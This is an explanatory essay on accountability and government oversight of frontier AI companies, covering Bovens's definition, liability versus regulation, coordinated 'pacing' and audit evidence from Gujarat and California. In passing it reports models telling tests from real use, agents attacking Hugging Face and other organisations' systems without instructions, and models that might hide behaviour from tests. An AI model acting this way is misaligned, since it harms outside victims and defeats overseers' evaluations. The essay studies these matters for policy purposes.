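# Accountability and Government Oversight in the Transition to Transformative AI

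## What do accountability and oversight mean for advanced AI?

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, accountability means that an organisation that builds AI must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Oversight is the continuing supervision of such an organisation by a body with authority to obtain information and intervene. Both practices are much older than AI. Parliaments call ministers to account, and bank supervisors monitor banks. The two have become central to AI policy because a few companies build the most capable systems, and many people inside and outside those companies expect the technology to change economies and governments greatly. Advocates of stronger oversight hold that societies will handle that change better if the companies must answer to outside bodies, above all governments. Their critics would rather rely on markets,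 the companies' own discipline, or a general ability to absorb shocks.

### The technology and its vocabulary

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, text, images or decisions. Most current models learned to do this from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter, into a usable product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms this way. "Frontier" refers to the most capable current models, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends it to the agents and robots that run on them. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. Examples in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but a company can lose this status if it falls behind as models improve.

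An AI agent can plan a task, carry it out in several steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, taking actions on the web and handing tasks to other agents as examples. If a user wants to arrange a trip, a chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent may also buy the tickets. Because no one has to approve each step, it is harder to say afterwards who decided what.

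A model evaluation tests what a model can do, where it fails and what effects it might have. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model could help a novice develop a biological weapon. In red teaming, a related method, people search for ways to make the model misbehave. Evaluations supply most of the evidence that AI overseers depend on. However, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so evaluations could miss a dangerous ability before release.

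Transformative AI is AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project and described three ways a technology might qualify. AI might do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that drives such a change. It might perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself drive the change. None of these requires a machine with every human ability, so the term is looser than "artificial general intelligence" (a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can) or "superintelligence" (one far beyond people in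 nearly every field). But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. The term therefore conveys the stakes better than it identifies when a legal duty should begin.

Rapid change strains institutions because most of them learn slowly. A legislature waits for evidence, a regulator has to hire and train staff, and courts settle the meaning of a rule over years of cases. By then, the technology that prompted the rule may have given way to another. This is usually called the pacing problem. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A United Nations scientific panel repeated the warning in July 2026, when Yoshua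 Bengio said that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. (The two warnings are not independent, since Bengio chairs the group behind the first and co-chairs the UN panel.) UNRIC's *AI explained*, a United Nations summary of the panel's findings, counts more than 40 existing AI governance frameworks and guidelines and adds that hardly anyone tests whether they work.

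### Bovens's definition of accountability

In political speech "accountable" is often a compliment, meaning roughly open, fair and responsible. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), found that use too vague to establish whether any given official is accountable at all. In another paper Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls it accountability as a virtue and sets it against accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement that an observer can look for and find present or absent. The mechanism links an actor, whose conduct is at issue, to a forum, the person or body that receives the account. It exists when seven conditions hold:

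1. the actor answers to a particular forum, and not to the world at large;
2. it has a duty to come forward, and is not free to stay silent;
3. its account gives reasons as well as facts;
4. the subject of the account is what the actor itself did;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can reach a judgement on the answers;
7. consequences for the actor may follow.

Scholars have disagreed about the last condition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of a penalty, because without it the actor is only supplying information. He chose the milder word "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without the power to punish anyone, and audit offices that expose waste usually leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

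Bovens wrote about public officials and the European Union, whereas a frontier developer is a private company to which voters delegated no power. His definition of accountability still applies, because it does not require that the forum gave the actor its power. A court, for example, can hold people to account without having appointed them. But the definition does not settle who has the standing to call a developer to account, and much of the two sides' dispute over AI is about that question.

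### Transparency, answerability and oversight

Transparency means that information is available. Bovens treats it as a precondition of accountability rather than accountability itself, because information can be public without any particular forum examining it. Answerability goes further by giving the actor a duty to inform and explain, but it does not include consequences. A company whose executives must testify before a committee that has no power to act afterwards is answerable but not accountable.

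Oversight differs from accountability mainly in timing. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns conduct that has already occurred, whereas an overseer follows an activity as it happens and can step in before it ends. A court that hears one lawsuit against a company holds it to account without overseeing it. Testing alone is not oversight either. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order developers to fix the faults it finds.

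The tools differ in timing in the same way. Licences, tests before release and limits on what a developer may train apply before harm occurs. Incident reporting (a duty to tell an authority, within a set time, about a serious failure or near miss), investigations, fines and damages apply after something has gone wrong. Later checks have better evidence because investigators can examine what happened, but some harms cannot be repaired. Earlier checks can prevent such harms, but whoever makes them has to judge on thin evidence and will sometimes block a safe product. Bovens concedes that the distinction is less clear in practice, because people who expect hard questions later behave differently now. His example is the Danish parliamentary committee on European affairs, to which ministers must explain their position before they leave for Brussels.

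### One published safety report, taken element by element

Suppose a company releases a new model and, on the same day, publishes a safety report describing its tests, the results and the safeguards, even though no law requires it to. (Several jurisdictions now have laws requiring such reports.) This company already does more than most. Developers call these documents model cards or system cards, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 deployed agents it covered.

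When a company publishes its test results on its website, the company is clearly the actor, but there is no forum. Bovens requires that the account go to a specific forum, whereas a website is open to everyone and nobody in particular has a duty to read it. A statute or a contract with an outside body could name a forum. It is also doubtful that the company has a duty to give an account. Bovens accepts duties that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits, so a company that promised in advance to publish its test results is under some obligation. But the company can rewrite its promise, which it could not do with a statute.

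The report explains what the tests found but only partly justifies the release. To justify it, the company would have to argue that those findings made the release acceptable. It would do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The report contains even less about the company's conduct. A safety report mostly describes how the model behaves, while accountability concerns how the company behaved, including who approved the release, which staff objected, and which tests were dropped for lack of time. A dated record of the decision would provide that information.

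A body that holds an AI company to account needs the power to demand documents and interview staff, because the company can otherwise ignore its questions. It also needs people who know what to ask for. Many academics, journalists and rivals will judge the company, but by different standards, and without an agreed one the company can dismiss an unfavourable verdict as one opinion among many. For this reason, *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, lists standards as a separate element and holds that the accountability relationship fails if any element is absent.

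Customers may leave and press coverage may be harsh, and Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. But the example lacks a consequence that reliably follows from a bad finding, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

A maker of AI-based medical devices in the United States faces something much closer to the complete set. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) condenses Bovens's conditions to information, debate and judgment, and rates several existing arrangements against them. It rates the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates those devices, as "strong" because the agency reviews evidence before sale, convenes advisory committees, collects reports of adverse events, and can recall a device, change its label or withdraw its authorisation. It rates the software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend as "strained",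 because trade secrecy blocks the information and no forum exists in which the developer must explain errors. These ratings are the judgements of a single author, who asks other raters to check them. The contrast still shows that the missing elements are ordinary parts of administrative law. It is less certain that they would work as well on frontier models, since most of the devices are narrow programs that FDA reviewers can still assess.

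### Control: who can stop the system?

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as belonging to identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it while that still changes the outcome, and who answer for failing to do so. The paper separates technical control (whether anyone can monitor or stop the system) from institutional control (whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop). A shutdown switch provides technical control, but it is of little use if the employee beside it expects to be fired for pressing it.

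Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, alongside orders, laws and financial incentives. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat it as a part of control, because they reason that people may not use a stop power if they never have to explain why not. Accountability and control can each exist without much of the other. A court that awards damages for an irreversible harm holds the company to account without having controlled what it did. A chief executive who can halt any training run has the power to stop, but if she never has to explain her decisions, she does not meet the last condition of Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control.

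The safety report does worse on this test than on Bovens's. The company's staff can detect problems and its executives can stop a release, but outsiders can only ask, warn or publish. Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors with lasting, employee-level access whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026, would not change that by themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for money, can escalate through known steps from question to warning to order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They found no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything. Reversal is harder still, because although a developer can switch off a model on its own servers, it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may have downloaded.

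*Who Can Say No?* also applies the distinction between answerability and accountability to records. A record of who made a decision provides answerability, but it provides accountability only if the resulting explanation can lead to correction, remedy or sanction. Among other measures, the paper proposes publishing two clocks that compare the time taken to build a system with the time taken to check it. The case for these proposals rests on analogies with banking, aviation and older offices, not on a trial in an AI company, and three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper's definition of control can be used as a checklist independently of the proposals.

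### The forums to which a developer can answer

Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums. AI has no established professional forum, so engineers face nothing like the disciplinary tribunal that can call a physician to account. For a company, the board of directors is also a forum.

| Forum | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Board | Question executives, refuse a release, replace the chief executive |
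| Auditor | Compare the company's practice with a stated standard and report the result |
| Regulator | Where the law allows, demand information, order changes, fine the company or block a product |
| Court | Compel evidence, rule on whether the company broke the law, award damages or issue orders |
| Legislature | Summon witnesses, publish findings, change the law or the budget |
| Public | Criticise, stop buying, vote for politicians who promise action |

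The public has the least power to compel an answer, yet those who favour markets give it the most weight. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses Hoffman and Beato's case for "permissionless innovation", in which developers release products without prior approval. Customers then act as the forum, punishing poor performance or inadequate information by taking their business elsewhere. This can hold developers accountable for faults that customers notice and suffer themselves, and it works faster than a lawsuit. It does little for people harmed by a product they never bought.

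Answering to several forums creates what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Each forum applies its own criteria, so an actor can satisfy one while failing another. For example, a board may reward an early release that a regulator would have delayed. When forums look inside the company, they meet the reverse problem, that of many hands. A model passes through many teams before release, and no single person seems to have made the decision to release it. A court can get around this by fining the company as a whole, or a legislature can summon the chief executive to answer for everyone. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to make a named person responsible for every consequential decision, but they acknowledge that people who face too much personal risk choose whatever is easiest to defend.

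## Why might accountability make the transition to advanced AI smoother?

The case for accountability combines five claims. If AI developers must answer to outside bodies, they may have to pay for harms they cause others. Rivals may accept limits that none of them would adopt alone. Governments may learn what they need to know before they have to decide, and someone may find errors while they can still be corrected. The public may also be more willing to accept the changes AI brings. Each claim has its own premise, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

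### Harms that fall on outsiders

A developer loses sales if its model gives customers bad answers, but it may lose nothing if the model helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers and patients suffer. Economists call this kind of cost to outsiders an externality. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing costs they don't bear, even if their managers are conscientious, because rivals that spend less can charge less or release sooner. Accountability can correct this by making companies pay for harm afterwards or take precautions beforehand. This argument depends on much of the possible damage falling on people who have no dealings with the developer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that rules influence which uses of a technology make money, and he expects the worst outcomes from a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors.

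Courts already make companies pay for some harms to strangers, so advocates of government oversight have to explain why lawsuits are not enough. The standard analysis, economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compares liability, which works through the threat of damages, with regulation, which sets safety requirements in advance. It identifies four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

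Developers know far more about their models than governments do, which is a reason to favour lawsuits over regulation. A developer that could be sued for damages is still free to choose the cheapest effective precaution, while a regulator that knows less may require the wrong one.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500bn of harm, which is an expected loss to society of $5bn. A firm worth $50bn would go bankrupt long before it had paid $500bn, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of $50bn, or $0.5bn. Its incentive to prevent the harm is therefore a tenth of what it should be. A safeguard that costs $1bn and halves the risk would save society $2.5bn on average but save the firm only $0.25bn, so a firm that considers only its own losses would not buy it.

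A sum of $500bn is large but not outlandish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own judgement rather than a measured estimate. The firm in the example is smaller than some real developers. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth enough to pay $500bn, so only a bigger disaster would cause more damage than it could pay for. The gap between the damage and what the firm can pay is widest for a small company that releases a very capable model.

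The chance that a firm will escape a successful lawsuit also favours regulation. Victims may not know that an AI system was involved, or may be unable to prove which one. If the firm in the example has only a 50% chance of being successfully sued, its expected loss falls to $0.25bn, a twentieth of society's.

In most industries, lawsuits are cheaper than regulation because courts cost money only after something goes wrong, whereas a regulator needs a budget every year. This cost advantage is smaller for frontier AI, where a regulator would have only a handful of companies to supervise.

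Shavell's conditions therefore favor regulation in some respects and liability in others. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), reaches a similar result in theory. Regulation alone fails because the regulator knows too little, liability alone fails because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay, and using both is generally better. The model was not written about AI, but it helps explain why so many AI proposals begin with duties to report. Such duties reduce the regulator's ignorance, which is the main argument against letting a regulator decide.

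Lawsuits can also discourage useful products. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that because courts make mistakes, firms cannot predict what they will owe, and some decide not to innovate. A safety standard set in advance can help if meeting it reduces the penalty or, in some cases, removes liability. This would suit AI developers, but a weak standard would then protect a careless company. OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), opposes blanket exemptions from responsibility for severe harms.

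### Restraint that rivals will not adopt alone

A company that would like to be more careful may fear losing its place to a less careful rival. Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend six more months testing a model. If both test, each earns $8bn. If neither tests, each earns $6bn, because accidents drive customers away from both. If only one tests, it earns $2bn and its rival earns $12bn. Each company earns more by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $6bn instead of $8bn. Economists call this a collective-action problem. With a $5bn fine for skipping, a company that skips earns $7bn if its rival tests and $1bn if its rival does not, which is $1bn less than it would earn by testing in either case. Both companies then test and earn $8bn, so in this example both gain from a rule that binds them both.

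Amodei's essay of September 2026 applies this reasoning to the whole industry. He writes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he proposes "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He wants to act now because AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He argues that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it learning to control the models. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

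The Anthropic co-founder's three-step plan addresses a collective-action problem, in which no company will hold back unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. Embedded evaluators therefore come first. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though some forms of that agreement are legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

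Many people in the industry share his premise. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. An earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways to organise a pause after a model fails a safety test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit to a shared auditor, or be required by law to pause. The voluntary versions will achieve less when companies have more to gain by cheating.

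David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off AI policy, denies that there is a collective-action problem. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports his reply to Amodei that Anthropic is at the frontier and needs nobody's permission to slow down. This view later gained some support when Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). So a leading company can slow down somewhat on its own. But six weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants, and a company in third place has less time to spare. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it.

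*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, moves from voluntary agreement towards law. It outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing in general. According to Common Dreams, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, and the government could block models that testers judge unsafe.

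### Information, correction and consent

Governments also need time to prepare. Suppose an agency needs three years to hire experts, build secure computers and learn to test models, but clear evidence of danger arrives only one year before the harm. To be ready in time, the agency has to start two years before that evidence exists. Information-gathering duties let it start without first deciding what to forbid. OpenAI's blueprint says policymakers currently have little way of seeing how far AI has begun to automate its own development, and proposes that the Commerce Department's model-testing centre (then called CAISI and now CAISSI) measure this. The information helps only if officials can understand it and will act on it.

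Outside checks may also find errors early. Staff who have worked on a model for months may overlook a fault or have reasons to keep quiet about it, and an evaluator with access to the training process can see decisions that a test of the finished product would miss. Disclosure by one company can prompt another to look for similar problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Such checks depend on errors leaving traces and on someone being able to undo the damage, so they fail for a model that hides its behaviour from every test, or for an open-weight model after release.

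Public consent is harder to assess. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, warns in *The closing window for AI governance* that as AI replaces workers, fascination could turn into anxiety and a backlash could block useful applications. OpenAI says that representative government should decide how society manages the risks, and Amodei values extra time partly because the public needs it to deliberate. People plausibly accept disruption more readily when they can question and remove those responsible. But neither OpenAI nor CFG shows that oversight has this effect, and a regulator that misses a disaster could leave the public more distrustful.

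### Radical Optionality

The most complete argument for building oversight before deciding how to use it comes from two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Their published essay makes four assumptions:

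1. there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years;
2. nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them;
3. a technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight;
4. building the institutions to govern it takes years, so governments cannot wait until it exists.

A preview version of the essay listed a fifth assumption, that Winter and Bullock expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, especially with sensible governance. Without it, pessimists can accept the argument too. But the published essay still relies on a similar assumption when it argues against strict regulation, because Winter and Bullock prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

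Winter and Bullock think that leaving AI to the market now could lead to worse regulation later. They agree with free-market writers that governments often regulate new technologies badly, and they think overregulation of nuclear power may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths because people kept breathing smoke from other fuels. But almost nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. If transformative AI has military uses on that scale, governments will eventually intervene, and an unprepared government is more likely to do so harshly or incompetently.

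Winter and Bullock also reject the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form forbids an activity until someone proves it safe. Some scholars defend applying it to AI by arguing that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent an extinction, for example by stopping a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies stopped. They are nearly as doubtful about writing detailed rules for future technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. CFG similarly worries that the European Union's AI Act may commit institutions to an approach that does not fit how AI develops.

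The remaining measures would help governments prepare. Governments would require developers to report to officials and publish some information, then add audits. They would protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard their models against theft, share information with allies and hire more experts than they currently need. Congress would leave state AI laws in place until it had something to replace them with. Agencies rather than legislatures would define which models the rules cover, because statutes are slow to change. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100m to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6m.

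Winter and Bullock call for reporting duties and audits now but postpone limits on what companies may build or release. Reporting duties and audits are binding, so the approach is not simply capacity before binding rules, as it is often described. In the terms used earlier, their programme creates answerability now while preparing for consequences later. They give no threshold at which a government should move from one to the other, although they mention rules that take effect automatically when a specified condition occurs.

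They also consider the danger that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. To guard against this, they propose supervision by elected politicians and measures that are hard to abuse. They leave out wider emergency powers for the same reason, since a government could turn those against its opponents.

### A break-even calculation for $100m a year

Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, the 5% chance that it works would justify its cost a thousand times over. Whether that is true depends on the stakes. A thousandfold return on a $100m budget is $100bn on average, so the measure would have to produce $2tn of benefit if it worked. That is conceivable for a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, but it is four times the entire $500bn harm in the earlier example.

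A more modest test is whether spending $100m a year on oversight would pay for itself by reducing the risk of that one harm. If the yearly chance of harm is 1%, the expected loss is $5bn a year, so oversight breaks even by removing 2% of the risk, which lowers the chance from 1% to 0.98%. If there is only a 5% chance that oversight works at all, it has to remove 40% of the risk when it does work.

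| Yearly chance of a $500bn harm | Expected yearly loss | Share of the risk that $100m must remove | Share if there is only a 5% chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50bn | 0.2% | 4% |
| 1% | $5bn | 2% | 40% |
| 0.1% | $500m | 20% | Cannot break even |
| 0.01% | $50m | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

The result depends mostly on the chance of harm. Doubling the budget only doubles the required share, but people who disagree about AI can differ about the probability by a factor of a hundred or more. Someone who believes the top row will find $100m extremely cheap, while someone who believes the bottom row will find it a waste even if the agency does its job perfectly. A larger possible harm has the same effect as a higher probability, so Winter and Bullock's argument is much easier to accept for people who expect transformative AI.

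The table includes only public money. If AI brings society $500bn of benefits a year and the new duties reduce them by 1%, the loss is $5bn, which is fifty times the budget and equal to the expected harm in the 1% row. The argument therefore also depends on Winter and Bullock's claim that the burden on innovation is negligible. They have a good case for reporting. They calculate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They concede that audits are a heavier burden, though still fairly small if the rules are well designed, and they do not measure it.

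### What the opponents deny

People who trust markets argue that developers would suffer if they harmed others, because a catastrophe would ruin a company's reputation, frighten its customers and bring the regulation it fears. Amodei wants legislation, but he also provides some of the best evidence for this view. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. This can work without any regulator understanding the practice, and companies can copy it within months.

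But reputation restrains companies only when outsiders can see what they do and care about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the industry's best practice is good enough, so it doesn't reassure him that companies compete to match it while also racing to build more powerful models. He adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they think the employer wants to hear it. Reputation also has the same limit that Shavell found in liability, because a company can lose its good name and its market value only once. The market argument is therefore stronger for frequent, visible faults than for a single enormous one.

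The Trump administration objects that American rules do not bind China. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also warned about China and said that companies are responsible for making AI safe, as Saunders reports. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead in a technology with military uses, and the world would be no safer. This objection rejects the premise that one authority can restrain all the rivals who matter. The administration also considers many state rules too costly. In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill "unfixable", although it mainly required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and accept whistleblower lawsuits,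 according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration has been friendlier to voluntary checks, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026.

The China argument is much stronger against a slowdown than against a duty to report, which requires some paperwork but doesn't delay a developer's frontier work. How strong it is against a slowdown depends on the size of the American lead. The United States could delay for several months and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but it could hardly delay at all if its lead were six weeks. Amodei hopes to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping the theft of models. But this makes the global step of his plan harder, because the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* has already described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

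Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree that developers are usually best placed to catch errors. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and they doubt Winter and Bullock's assumption that transformative AI could arrive within ten years. They therefore think most protection should come from resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and repair harm wherever it arises. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so a spam filter or a bank's security check is a better place to stop the fraud. Confining AI to a few licensed companies would also make everyone depend on those companies' safeguards.

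Resilience also works against foreign and open-weight models, which a national regulator may never reach. OpenAI and CFG want more of it too, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour greater technical expertise in government and more transparency from developers of high-stakes systems. The two sides disagree mainly about control of development. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position because it began during a test inside OpenAI, before any sale. Although Hugging Face could have had better defences, only OpenAI could have stopped the test.

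Supporters of precaution think that government capacity is not enough without binding limits. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and Casar thinks slowing development is not enough. On this view, governments will not be able to correct a mistake after they have seen it. If AI speeds up its own development, irreversible harm may follow the first clear warning before any legislature can pass a law. OpenAI's blueprint is an example of the non-binding oversight that worries them. The government's testing centre would examine the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

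Winter and Bullock answer that a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so its supporters should back capacity in the meantime. This is persuasive unless reporting and testing replace limits, for instance because politicians feel less pressure to act once they have created a testing centre. They also answer that a ban in democracies would leave the research to authoritarian states. This is close to the administration's argument about China, and its strength also depends on how far behind those states are.

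## Does outside checking change how companies behave?

The case for audits and reporting duties depends on companies taking more care when outsiders check them. The best evidence comes from older industries, where researchers could compare many checked sites with similar unchecked ones. Outside checks reduced pollution and injuries in those industries, but auditors that companies hired themselves often gave the regulator false reports.

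### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and send its report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a factory that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

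*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules did little to keep auditors honest. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit, but a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. An auditor who reported violations could also expect the factory to hire someone more lenient the next year.

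The researchers worked with the regulator to change these incentives. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of them for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
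2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

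Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of these factories were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and that 7% were above it. The backchecks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors could write down a number slightly below 150 without measuring anything.

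Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as legal, while the backchecks found only about 56%. Under the new system, this gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the factories the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

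The effect on pollution was smaller. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191, against a legal limit of 30, so a factory could improve this much and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Water pollution fell, but air pollution showed no clear change.

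Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because they were the most likely to face serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold. A factory slightly above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit.

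The pollution result also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 of benefits, but this relies on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

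The factories received all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks.

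### Workplace inspections in California and beyond

A government can avoid the conflict of interest by sending its own inspectors. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not selected. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of company safety logs, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise after a visit.

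Levine (2012) presented the results to Congress in testimony with the same title. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Inspections did not noticeably reduce employment either. The best estimate was a 2.7% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is weaker. The confidence interval for sales runs from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so inspections could have noticeably reduced these firms' sales without the study detecting it.

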